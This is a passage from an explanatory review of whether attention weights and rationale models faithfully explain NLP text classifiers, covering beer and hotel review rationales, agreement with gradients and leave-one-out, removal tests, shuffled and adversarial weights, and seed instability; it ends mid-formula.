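The bars with the subscript 1 mean that the differences between two neighbouring words' probabilities for each class are added up, ignoring their signs. The sum is 0.2 between "smells" and "sweet" and 1.5 between "sweet" and "and". Over the whole phrase, d is about 0.23 and the penalty about 0.27. Both would be zero if all five words had the same probabilities. The penalty is a version of Lei and colleagues' penalty for switches that uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no choices.

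The model minimises its prediction error plus the two penalties, each multiplied by 0.03 for beer and 0.02 for hotels.

### Precision and coherence of the explanations

Antognini and colleagues trained their model on 1.59 million beer reviews and 140,000 hotel reviews, without removing the correlations between aspects. These correlations averaged 71.8% for beer and 63.0% for hotels. The hotel reviews include ratings for service, cleanliness, value, location and the room. They counted ratings of three stars or more as positive and the rest as negative.

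They trained two attention models on the same data, one with softmax weights and the other with sparse weights from sparsemax. Both have a separate encoder, attention layer and classifier for every aspect. The table below compares their rationale precision on the 994 labelled beer reviews with the earlier results.

| Model | Training reviews | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (Lei and colleagues) | decorrelated | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
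| Hard selection (Lei and colleagues) | decorrelated | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| HardKuma (Bastings and colleagues) | decorrelated | 98.1% | 96.8% | 89.8% |
| Attention per aspect (Antognini and colleagues) | ordinary | 44.9% | 51.3% | 32.9% |
| Sparse attention per aspect (Antognini and colleagues) | ordinary | 74.5% | 87.0% | 42.8% |
| Multi-Target Masker (Antognini and colleagues) | ordinary | 96.7% | 96.6% | 81.7% |

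Most of these models selected 13 or 14% of words for appearance and 7% for smell and palate. Sparse attention selected 4 or 5%, about six words per review, so its precision is less impressive than it looks next to that of the other models.

The masker's results are impressive, because it learned from reviews that Lei and colleagues had considered too confusing to train on, and it was still on average 1.1 points more precise than their hard-selection model. But HardKuma, another hard-selection model, which Antognini and colleagues left out of their comparison, was more precise than the masker on all three aspects, and by eight points on palate. HardKuma did have the easier training data.

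The sentences of the hotel reviews are not labelled, so Antognini and colleagues used topic coherence there. For each aspect, they listed the words that a model associated with it most strongly across the dataset, then measured how much more often these words occur together than chance would predict. Averaged over lists of 5 to 30 words, the scores on hotel reviews were 0.432 for the masker, 0.360 for attention, 0.235 for sparse attention and 0.165 for hard selection. On beer reviews they were 0.295, 0.252, 0.150 and 0.207, in the same order.

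Ordinary attention ranked second on coherence in both datasets, clearly ahead of hard selection. It also beat sparse attention, although sparse attention had been much more precise on the labelled reviews. Precision and coherence can disagree because coherence doesn't measure how well a model picks out words in individual reviews. A model could associate sensible words with smell over thousands of reviews and still highlight irrelevant words in each one. Whether attention looks noisier than the other methods therefore depends partly on which kind of noise is measured.

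Human judges also checked the word lists for "intruders", words that don't belong to the aspect. *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems* (Antognini, 2022), the doctoral thesis that includes this work, reports about 1.9 times fewer intruders for the masker than for the other methods.

### Accuracy with and without explanations

The table below shows the macro F1 scores that Antognini reports in the thesis for both datasets. The plain model is a convolutional network that takes the full review as input and produces no explanation.

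| Model | What the predictor reads | Beer | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | every word | 76.45 | 90.30 |
| Plain model with one attention layer for all aspects | every word | 77.06 | 90.12 |
| Attention per aspect | every word | 78.50 | 90.21 |
| Sparse attention per aspect | every word | 77.62 | 90.23 |
| Hard selection | only the kept words | 76.62 | 87.52 |
| Multi-Target Masker | every word, scaled by its probability | 78.55 | 89.94 |
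| Plain model with the masks added | every word, plus the masks | 78.94 | 90.79 |

Attention did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. The model with attention per aspect scored 0.09 points below the plain model on hotels and about two points above it on beer. Some of the gain on beer probably comes from the encoder, since these attention models use an LSTM instead of a convolutional network. In the fairest comparison, which only adds an attention layer to the plain model, F1 rose by 0.61 points on beer and fell by 0.18 on hotels.

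Hard selection is the only method in the table with a substantial loss, and only on hotels, where it scored 2.78 points below the plain model. On beer, it scored 0.17 points above the plain model but 1.88 below attention per aspect. The beer result is consistent with that of Lei and colleagues, whose predictor came close to the accuracy of their full-text model while using only a few words.

Antognini and colleagues suspect that correlated ratings helped hard selection on beer. A model that can't find the words about smell can select words about taste and still usually predict the smell rating correctly. Another of their baselines predicts only whether a review is mostly positive or mostly negative, and gives the same answer for every aspect. It still reached 73.01 on beer and 85.91 on hotels, so the scores that depend on finding the right words for each aspect cover a range of only about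 six points.

The loss on hotels is also hard to interpret because the hard-selection model, besides deleting words, had the disadvantage of learning each rating separately, while the other neural models learned all of them together. When ratings are correlated, joint training can use each one to help learn the others. The comparison doesn't include a neural network that reads the full review but learns one rating at a time, which would be needed to isolate the effect of deleting words. The only other models trained on one rating at a time were linear classifiers, which scored 87.17 on hotels, slightly below hard selection.

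The masker on its own tied with attention on beer. On hotels it scored 0.36 points below the plain model and was slightly worse on each of the five ratings. Antognini and colleagues acknowledge that it does slightly worse than attention there, but note that it has 2.5 times fewer parameters. A gap this small could be chance, since the scores are reported without any measure of how much they vary between training runs. Still, the hotel results are no evidence that the masker completely avoids losing accuracy.

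The variant that scores highest on both datasets uses the masks as an extra input. Antognini and colleagues took the finished masks from the masker, appended each word's mask probabilities to its vector, and trained the plain model on the result. F1 rose by 2.49 points on beer and by 0.49 on hotels, so the masks clearly contain useful information. But this model receives every word at full strength and does not have to use the masks, so a word outside the smell rationale can influence the smell prediction as much as any other. Nobody has shown that the masks explain this model's predictions.

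This matters for the paper's main claim because the abstract says the Multi-Target Masker had the highest F1 on every rating simultaneously, but only the variant did. The model whose masks limit the predictor's input was slightly less accurate than attention on one dataset and equally accurate on the other.

### Correlated ratings as a cause of noise

Attention was far more precise in Lei and colleagues' experiment than in Antognini and colleagues'. Its precision was 80.6% in the first and 44.9% in the second on appearance, 88.4% and 51.3% on smell, and 65.3% and 32.9% on palate. The 32.9% on palate is not much better than the 24.9% that Lei and colleagues' linear model achieved.

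The most obvious explanation is the training data. In ordinary reviews, a drinker who finds a beer delicious usually rates its smell highly too. "Delicious" therefore helps predict the smell rating, and an attention model trained only to predict ratings is not penalized for giving the word a high weight. In the decorrelated reviews, a delicious beer may well smell bad, so the model has to rely on words about smell.

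An example from Antognini and colleagues' appendix fits this explanation. They also trained their models on a set of beer reviews with an average correlation of only 27.2% and no taste rating. In one of these reviews, attention still highlighted words about taste, presumably because those words helped predict the other ratings.

The training data can't be the whole explanation, because the two attention models differ in other ways. Lei and colleagues predicted a number and trained a separate model for each aspect, using a different type of encoder. Antognini and colleagues predicted a positive or negative label, and their beer data had about 13 positive ratings for every negative one. A model can score well on such lopsided data by detecting a few signs of a bad review, whichever aspect they concern.

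Correlated ratings also affect hard selection. Antognini and colleagues mention in a footnote, without figures, that Lei and colleagues' models performed significantly worse when trained on the original data. The precision table's figures of 45% for attention and 96% for hard selection are therefore not a fair comparison, because only the hard-selection model was trained on decorrelated reviews. When both were, the gap was 15.7 points on appearance, 6.7 on smell and 14.9 on palate.

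The masker did well without decorrelated reviews, and a likely reason is that its aspects compete for each word. If the model uses "delicious" to predict the smell rating, it has to take some of the word's probability away from taste, where the word is more useful. Attention layers for different aspects don't compete, so all four can give their largest weight to "delicious", in which case at least three are wrong according to the sentence labels.

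### Missing penalties on length and continuity

In both studies, the models compared with attention are penalized for scattered selections, and attention is not. The difference shows most clearly in the beer review where attention switched between aspects 56 times and the masker 3 times. The review covers four aspects one after another, so three is the smallest possible number of switches.

One could add a similar penalty to an attention model, for example by penalizing differences between the weights of neighbouring words. Antognini and colleagues do not report such a model, so it is impossible to tell how much of the tidiness comes from the masker's design and how much from the penalties. However, they write that their own model produces "meaningless" masks when it trains on prediction error alone, because it concentrates on certain words, so by their account the design alone is not enough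 to produce clean explanations.

The continuity penalty probably improves precision as well as tidiness, because the labels cover whole sentences and the neighbours of a correct word are therefore usually correct too. In the example review, a model that selects all of "smells quite strongly of sweet apricot and peach" gets eight correct words for smell, including "quite", "of" and "and". An attention model that selects the eight words with the strongest signals in the whole review may take them from different sentences, and any word from outside the sentences labelled for smell counts as an error.

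Attention is also at a disadvantage because of how its rationales are extracted. Bastings and colleagues describe Lei and colleagues' procedure as selecting a fixed percentage of the words with the highest scores. This means selecting words for smell even in a review that never mentions it, and all of those words count as errors. The generator matches that percentage only on average, so it can select nothing in such a review and more in one that describes the smell at length. The masker can do the same because it has an irrelevant class. Matching the average length of the rationales makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't remove this advantage.

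### Sentence labels and what the model used

An explanation of a smell rating that highlights "delicious" is poor by the standard of the sentence labels. But precision measures only plausibility, so attention's low precision on ordinary reviews does not show whether it was faithful.

Suppose a classifier has learned to use words about taste to predict smell ratings, because beers that taste good usually get good smell ratings. A faithful rationale would include those words, which would lower its precision. Attention's 32.9% on palate could therefore accurately reflect a classifier that made little use of the words about palate. It could also misrepresent a classifier that did use the right words, if the encoder had already mixed their information into the vectors of other words. A comprehensiveness test would help distinguish these cases, but neither study ran one on its attention models.

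## Whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance

In 2019, two groups tested whether attention weights show which words a classifier relies on. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with two other measures of each word's importance, and Serrano and Smith removed the encoder outputs with the largest weights to see whether the prediction changed. Both groups found the weights a poor guide when a recurrent encoder had combined information from different words, and a better one when the classifier handled each word separately. Other researchers have since disputed whether agreement between measures is a fair test.

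### Gradients, leave-one-out and Kendall's tau

Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they calculated the gradient, which measures the output's sensitivity to each word, because they wanted to know how much each word matters given the attention shown in the heatmap. They ignored the gradient's sign, so a word that pushes strongly towards either label counts as important. For leave-one-out, they removed one word at a time and ran the whole classifier again on the shortened text.

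Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings of the same words agree. It goes through every pair of words and checks whether both rankings put the same word higher:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, unrelated ones about 0, and exactly reversed ones −1. Here is an invented example for the text "the ending was awful":

| Word | Attention weight | Change in probability when removed |
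|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| ending | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| was | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Four words make six pairs. Both columns rank "awful" above each of the other words and "was" above "the", so four pairs are in the same order. The other two pairs, "ending" with "was" and "ending" with "the", are in opposite orders. Tau is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.37 means that about 68% of pairs are in the same order. For two unrelated rankings, the share would be about 50%.

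### Agreement under recurrent and averaging encoders

Jain and Wallace used seven classification datasets, each with two labels. For each dataset, they trained one classifier with a bidirectional LSTM and another with a much simpler encoder, which transforms each word's vector without using the words around it. They call the simpler version "average" because its attention layer takes a weighted average of these single-word vectors. The table shows the mean tau between attention weights and the other measures, with one number for each label in every cell.

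| Dataset | Average length in words | Gradient, LSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 20 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.29, 0.40 |
| Baseball or hockey posts (20 Newsgroups) | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
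| World or business news (AG News) | 36 | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| Hospital discharge summaries, diabetes | 1,858 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Hospital discharge summaries, anaemia | 2,188 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |

With the LSTM, the weights agreed only modestly with either measure, and on the baseball and hockey posts they hardly agreed. With the averaging encoder, tau between the weights and gradients ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 on every dataset. Jain and Wallace found the same contrast in question answering and in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

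They also checked how well gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other. On average, tau between these two was 0.2 to 0.25 higher than tau between either of them and the LSTM's attention weights, though the sentence-pair task was an exception.

Jain and Wallace suspect that the cause is the LSTM's mixing of information from different words. The formulas for the gradient show how mixing could lower the agreement. Write ŷ for the output, xₜ for the input of word t, and c for the weighted average of the vectors hᵢ. With the attention weights held fixed, the gradient for word t is:

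averaging encoder: ∂ŷ/∂xₜ = αₜ (∂ŷ/∂c · ∂hₜ/∂xₜ)

recurrent encoder: ∂ŷ/∂xₜ = Σᵢ αᵢ (∂ŷ/∂c · ∂hᵢ/∂xₜ)

With the averaging encoder, a word can affect the output only through its own vector, so its gradient contains its own attention weight as a factor. A word in the recurrent encoder affects the output through the vectors at all positions, so its gradient depends on the weights at all those positions. In "not good", for example, "not" can have a large gradient despite a small weight, because it also affects the vector for "good".

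The high agreement under the averaging encoder therefore follows partly from the arithmetic, so it isn't evidence that those models learned better attention. But it does show that a word's weight is a reasonable guide to its importance when the vector at each position contains information about that word only.

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the comparison on hospital notes of about 2,600 to 3,900 words. The tasks included predicting whether a patient would return to intensive care within 30 days or die within a year. Mean tau between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 with an LSTM and from 0.55 to 0.89 with a simple encoder. Two of the three researchers had designed the original study, so the replication isn't independent, but it shows the pattern also holds for long professional texts.

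### Unimportant words and unnecessary attention

Tau counts every pair of words equally, although readers of a heatmap care mostly about the few darkest words. In the example above, attention and leave-one-out both score "awful" far higher than any other word, but tau is only 0.33 because they order the three unimportant words differently.

The problem grows with the length of the text. A review of 179 words has 15,931 pairs of words, and in 89% of them neither word is among the ten with the largest weights. If attention and gradients ranked the same ten words at the top, in the same order, but their rankings of the other 169 words were unrelated, tau would be only about 0.11.

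Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may lower tau artificially, but doubt that this explains their results. Irrelevant words should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was considerably higher, and the agreement under the averaging encoder, which was higher too. These replies show that the LSTM's attention weights behave differently from the other measures, but not that they differ on the important words, since gradients and leave-one-out might agree with each other about the order of hundreds of words with tiny effects. Jain and Wallace accept that attention may agree well with the other measures on the top few words, but they did not test this, partly because it is unclear how many words to include.

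Another objection is that some of these classifiers barely need attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the LSTM classifiers with every attention weight fixed at the same value. F1 fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the baseball and hockey posts, and from 0.964 to 0.960 on the news articles. They excluded both datasets from their later experiments, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This may help explain the very low tau on the baseball and hockey posts, because learning to put the weights on the right words does little to improve a classifier that works almost as well with equal weights.

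Agreement can be low even when attention improves a classifier's performance. On the diabetes summaries, replacing the learned attention weights with equal weights reduced F1 from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention clearly helped, but the tau between attention and gradients was still only 0.47 and 0.38. In the study of hospital notes, adding attention to an LSTM improved the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a model separates the two labels, by 8 to 13 percentage points, but agreement was no better.

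Wiegreffe and Pinter also found evidence that an LSTM's attention weights contain useful information about individual words. They trained a classifier that processes each word separately, and combined its word vectors using weights copied from the LSTM model. On film reviews, F1 was 0.905 with the copied weights, 0.888 when the classifier learned its own weights, and 0.863 with equal weights. The order was the same on the other three datasets they tried. If the LSTM mixed information between words so thoroughly that its weights were no longer related to individual words, the copied weights should not have helped.

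This result supports using attention to find informative words. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because it shows that another classifier can make good use of the highlighted words, but the LSTM model may have relied on different ones.

### Whether measures of importance should agree at all

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should stop judging attention by its rank correlation with other methods. They compared attention with five attribution methods on five datasets: LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP. The last four methods compare the text with a blank or reference input.

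They give three reasons for rejecting the test:

- The attribution methods often disagree with one another, especially on transformers, so it is unclear which of them attention should match.
- Explanations that look alike can have a very low tau. For the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", most methods highlighted roughly the same words, but the average tau between them was 0.01.
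- The test assumes that there is one ideal ranking of the words. Several rankings may be equally good, particularly when a prediction depends on how two words relate to each other.

The second and third reasons are strong objections to treating tau as a score for faithfulness. The first is much weaker for the kind of classifier that Jain and Wallace studied. With an LSTM on IMDB reviews, tau ranged from 0.56 to 0.94 between pairs of the five attribution methods, but only from 0.20 to 0.25 between attention and each method. Some of the high values are unsurprising because one method builds on another, but LIME and Integrated Gradients work quite differently and still had a tau of 0.65. So on this task the methods largely agreed with one another but not with attention. The results were less clear for pairs of sentences. On one such dataset, attention agreed better with DeepLIFT (0.32) than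 LIME did (0.17).

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method depends on choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a word to be absent and what input to compare the text with. They cite a study of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They think it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting methods is correct, because the methods rest on different assumptions. Jain and Wallace's two measures differ in this way, since the gradient holds the attention weights fixed and leave-one-out lets them change.

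Low agreement with other measures is therefore a reason to doubt attention weights, and a fairly strong one for recurrent classifiers of single texts, but it cannot prove them unfaithful. Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people judge whether the explanations match their intuition, possibly alongside other diagnostic tests. Those judgments alone would be a poor replacement for agreement tests, since they measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

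### Removing the vector with the largest weight

Serrano and Smith's main tests directly measure how the prediction changes without a given encoder output, so they don't rely on another method as the standard.

Serrano and Smith trained classifiers on four datasets, which were Yahoo Answers questions with ten topics, IMDB film reviews with ten ratings, and Amazon and Yelp reviews with five ratings each. They used two designs in equal numbers. The hierarchical design, like the model of Yang and colleagues, combines word vectors into sentence vectors and then applies a final attention layer to the sentences. The "flat" design has a single attention layer over all the words. They built each design with a recurrent encoder, with a convolutional encoder that covers only two neighbours on each side, and with no encoder. This gave 24 classifiers, 16 of them with encoders.

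To remove a vector, they set its attention weight to zero and divided the remaining weights by their sum, so that they again added to 1. Without this rescaling, the blended vector would shrink towards zero in a way the classifier had never encountered in training. They then checked whether the predicted label changed. The table shows the results for the hierarchical classifiers with recurrent encoders, where each removed vector represents a sentence.

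| Dataset | Average number of sentences | Label changes when the top-weighted sentence is removed | Label changes when a random other sentence is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 16.2 | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 10.4% | 3.4% |

Removing the top-weighted sentence was two to five times as likely to change the label as removing a random one, so the weights carry information about importance. When removing the random sentence affected the output more, that sentence's weight was usually close to the top weight. But in about 86 to 91% of texts, removing the top-weighted sentence did not change the label.

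Serrano and Smith suggest that this is partly because the evidence for a label often appears more than once in a text. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to identify the topic. A result in their appendix supports this explanation. They repeated the test with a ranking that multiplies each attention weight by a gradient, and the top-ranked sentence changed the label in only 11 to 18% of texts. Few texts seem to contain one decisive sentence for any method to find, so the low percentages are weak evidence against attention in particular.

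Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) later found, in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, that attention is good at finding informative vectors on average. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They collected the top-weighted vector from every text in a dataset and estimated the mutual information between these vectors and the classifier's output. They did the same for the vectors ranked second, third and so on, then checked whether higher ranks were more informative, using a version of tau that gives more importance to the top of the ranking.

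This tau averaged 0.80 for additive attention and 0.45 for dot-product attention across datasets and encoders. It was 0.92 for additive attention with an LSTM, the combination that did worst in Jain and Wallace's comparison. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention weights and trained the rest of the model, tau fell on all 11 datasets. When they instead froze the encoder's outputs and trained a new attention layer, tau stayed the same or rose slightly. Attention layers therefore learn to give large weights to informative vectors.

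This is the best evidence for attention among these comparisons, but it supports only a narrow claim. The values describe ranks averaged over a whole dataset, so they cannot show that the top-weighted vector determined the label of any one review. A vector can also contain information about the label without the prediction depending on it, especially if an LSTM has copied the same information into many vectors. Wen and colleagues note that they have not linked the vectors back to the input words, which are what a heatmap shows.

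### How many removals it takes to change the label

Since one sentence or word rarely decides the label, Serrano and Smith also counted how many removals, in order of rank, it took to change the label. They compared four rankings:

- the attention weights;
- a random order;
- the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each attention weight, which estimates how much the prediction depends on that weight;
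- the attention weight multiplied by this gradient.

Ranking by attention usually took fewer removals to change the label than a random order, but often many more than ranking by gradient. In 10 of the 16 classifiers with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often did slightly better than the gradient alone.

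The gradient has an advantage in this test because it can be positive or negative. Suppose a review calls the acting great and the script awful, and the classifier predicts a negative rating. Both "great" and "awful" may reasonably receive large attention weights, but removing "great" makes the classifier more confident in the negative rating. The gradient ranking therefore puts "great" near the bottom, whereas attention weights are never negative and cannot show whether a word supports or opposes the prediction. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their test defines importance only by a word's effect on the predicted label, and that one could instead count influence towards any label.

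Attention may have found many of the influential vectors without indicating which label they supported. The missing sign is still a defect of the explanation, because someone who reads a heatmap as the reasons for a negative rating would assume that the dark words count towards it. Attention does well when only the first removal counts. Removing its top vector changed the label more often than removing the gradient's top vector in 14 of the 24 classifiers.

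Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) reach a similar conclusion by mathematical analysis in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*. They studied a classifier with a single layer of dot-product attention, in which each weight multiplies a vector that depends only on one word and its position. They showed that attention weights still differ from gradients and LIME, which they consider more informative. In one of their examples, all the methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient times input showed that it counted against a positive label. Attention ranked "popular" above "questionable". Attention weights can therefore mislead even without mixing, because they leave out what the vectors contain, as the example of "plot" and "drags" showed.

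### The reach of the encoder and its effect on accuracy

The number of removals also depended strongly on the encoder. In flat classifiers with recurrent encoders, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the hundreds of word vectors before the label changed. The label changed after far fewer removals with convolutional encoders, which mix only nearby words, and after even fewer with no encoder. They conclude that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few informative words across many vectors, so removing most of them doesn't change the prediction.

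This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixing, and does so without comparing attention to gradients. Part of the difference may have another cause, because classifiers without an encoder also changed their labels more easily when Serrano and Smith removed vectors at random. Even so, attention did better without an encoder, where its ranking was generally at least as good as the gradient's.

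A developer could therefore make attention weights easier to interpret by leaving out the encoder, but this can reduce accuracy. Jain and Wallace report that their averaging encoders classified about as well as LSTMs on tasks with two labels. On Serrano and Smith's harder tasks, with five or ten labels, flat classifiers without an encoder were less accurate than those with a recurrent encoder, by 3.2 percentage points on Yahoo Answers, 3.7 on IMDB, 4.1 on Yelp and 6.4 on Amazon.

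## Whether different attention weights give the same prediction

Suppose an encoder gives four words the values 2, 2, −1 and 2, and a classifier takes their weighted average using attention weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 1.4 + 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.2, or 1.7. With weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, it is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.1 + 1.4, also 1.7. The logistic function turns both averages into a probability of 0.85 for a positive label, but a heatmap would highlight the first word under the first set of weights and the last word under the second.

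This swap works because the two words have the same value. If the large weight moves to the third word, the blend drops to −0.1 and the probability to 0.48. A long review usually has many words that push the prediction in the same direction, so many swaps barely change it, as do less obvious combinations like the one for "the plot drags". The weights can vary even more when the prediction is confident, because the logistic function is nearly flat at its extremes. A blend of 5 gives a probability of 0.993, and a blend of 7 gives 0.999.

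Experiments are useful for finding out how different the alternative weights can be, and whether a trained attention layer would ever produce them.

### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace took a trained classifier, kept the encoder's outputs for a text, and randomly reassigned the attention weights to different words. They did this 100 times for each text and measured the change in the prediction by the total variation distance (TVD):

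TVD(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = ½ Σⱼ |ŷ₁ⱼ − ŷ₂ⱼ|

Here ŷ₁ⱼ and ŷ₂ⱼ are the probabilities of label j before and after the change. With two labels, the TVD is how much the probability of either label changes. If "positive" goes from 0.90 to 0.85, "negative" goes from 0.10 to 0.15, and the TVD is 0.05.

With an LSTM encoder, the median change in the prediction over the 100 shuffles was very small for many texts, even when one word had most of the weight. For the film review whose heatmap highlighted "waste", the median change was 0.006.

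One reason is that an LSTM gives the words in a text similar vectors. If the vectors were identical, every weighted average of them would be the same, so the weights would not matter. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured the cosine between each word's vector and the average vector of the text. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. It averaged 0.69 on IMDB, compared with 0.08 for vectors in random directions. When Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to keep the vectors further apart, shuffling the attention weights affected the predictions more.

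Small changes in probability can still cause errors when a prediction is borderline. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) reports how many percentage points of accuracy a recurrent classifier loses when its attention weights change.

| | SST | IMDB | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with ordinary attention | 83.4% | 90.7% | 96.4% | 66.7% |
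| Weights shuffled after training | −1.7 | −5.1 | −0.9 | −7.8 |
| Equal weights imposed after training | −0.8 | −6.3 | −0.7 | −6.3 |
| Equal weights during training as well | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Shuffling therefore does little harm on AG News but more on longer reviews. The last two rows also differ greatly on IMDB and Yelp. A classifier trained with ordinary attention comes to depend on it, while one trained with equal weights from the start learns to work without it.

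The losses were much larger for pairs of texts. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, shuffling the weights reduced accuracy by 41 points, from 75.7% to about 35%. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention over a single text is only a gate, which scales each vector up or down, and that its weights do not reflect the model's reasoning. But the design of their simpler pair model could by itself explain the drop in accuracy on pairs. Its last layer receives only a weighted average of the first sentence's vectors, so the second sentence can affect the prediction only through the weights. Shuffling them destroys most of the information about the second sentence, and accuracy falls to roughly chance for three labels. Calling the weights a gate also doesn't show that they are uninformative, since it can be useful to know which words a gate lets through.

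### Searching for the most different weights

Random shuffles rarely find the most extreme alternative, so Jain and Wallace also searched for one directly. They measured the difference between two sets of weights, α and β, by the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

KL(α‖β) = Σᵢ αᵢ ln(αᵢ / βᵢ)

JSD(α, β) = ½ KL(α‖m) + ½ KL(β‖m), where m = (α + β)/2

The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) in the top line is zero when the two sets of weights are identical and grows as they become more different. The JSD compares each set with their average, m, which keeps the result between 0 and ln 2, or about 0.69. It reaches 0.69 only if no word has weight in both sets. In the four-word example, the average is 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and the JSD is 0.25.

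For each text, Jain and Wallace searched for several sets of weights at once, aiming to make them as different as possible from the original weights and from one another. The search penalised any set that changed the prediction by a TVD of more than 0.01. They then recorded the largest JSD among the sets that stayed within this tolerance. On every dataset, many texts had alternatives with a JSD close to the maximum of 0.69. Whether the original weights were concentrated on one word made only a small difference.

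The main exception was hospital discharge summaries that the classifier labelled positive for diabetes. Shuffling the weights changed these predictions considerably, and the search found only alternatives with a low JSD. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words are very reliable signs of diabetes, so moving the weight away from them removes the evidence for a positive label. A summary labelled negative has no such words, so moving the weight hardly changes the prediction.

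For the positive cases, attention roughly meets the condition that different weights should give a different prediction. Anyone using attention to explain a diagnosis could therefore reasonably trust the heatmap of a positive case more than that of a negative case from the same classifier.

### Equal weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter, who objected to overwriting the weights separately for every text, replied with four tests. The simplest compared learned weights with equal weights. Equal weights clearly lowered F1 on the diabetes summaries but hardly at all on the news articles or the baseball and hockey posts. The drops on the other datasets were in between, from 0.938 to 0.899 on the anaemia summaries, from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB, and from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST.

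Wiegreffe and Pinter set aside datasets on which attention barely helps. That is fair in the general debate, but it doesn't make a heatmap from the news classifier more trustworthy. If that classifier works almost as well without attention, the heatmap deserves little trust as an explanation of its predictions, whatever the results on other datasets.

The test also measures whether a design needs attention, not whether a trained model uses it. The IMDB figures of Vashishth and colleagues show how much the two can differ.

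### Different random seeds

Neural networks start training from random parameters, so two runs of the same program produce somewhat different attention weights. To find out how much variation is normal, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seed and compared their attention weights with the original model's. The weights changed surprisingly little on SST. Changing the seed was enough to make them vary widely on negative Diabetes cases, so it is less remarkable that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for these texts.

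Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, studied this variation in more detail, with 10 seeds for most experiments and 100 for some. They used LSTM and convolutional encoders and compared the top 20% of words by attention weight across seeds. On average, 40 to 60% of these words differed. In one example, two classifiers correctly predicted the sentiment of the same text with high confidence, but their heatmaps highlighted completely different words. SST was again among the most stable datasets, and Diabetes was the least stable.

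Gradients and LIME scores varied with the seed much as attention weights did. This suggests that the trained models themselves differ, and that attention is not just measuring the same reasoning poorly. If two models rely on different words, faithful explanations of them should differ too, so instability across seeds is weak evidence that a heatmap is unfaithful to its own model. It is a better reason not to draw conclusions about the task, such as which words in a discharge summary indicate diabetes, from one training run.

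Madhyastha and Jain reduced the variation by averaging the network's parameters over the course of training, which lowered the divergence between seeds by about 60% in one comparison. Accuracy usually stayed the same or rose slightly, but with a convolutional encoder it fell from 87.4% to 85.9% on the Diabetes dataset.

Later studies found similar instability in transformers. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) fine-tuned the French language model CamemBERT to classify journalistic texts. Models with similar accuracy gave different explanations for texts on which they made the same prediction. A logistic regression on linguistic features did not have this problem but was less accurate. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained the small transformer DistilBERT five times, with different random seeds, to classify film-review sentences. The order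 of the attention weights was unstable for 14.5% of the word pairs compared, and training three times as long did not change this figure. The paper treats the result as preliminary.

### A whole model trained to use different weights

In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter had found that weights copied from the LSTM worked better than equal weights in a simpler classifier that processes each word separately. The same set-up can test alternative weights. If they are an equally good explanation, they should guide the simpler classifier equally well. To obtain alternatives that a real attention layer had computed, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second LSTM model to imitate the predictions of the original while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. The loss for each text is:

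loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ‖α_b)

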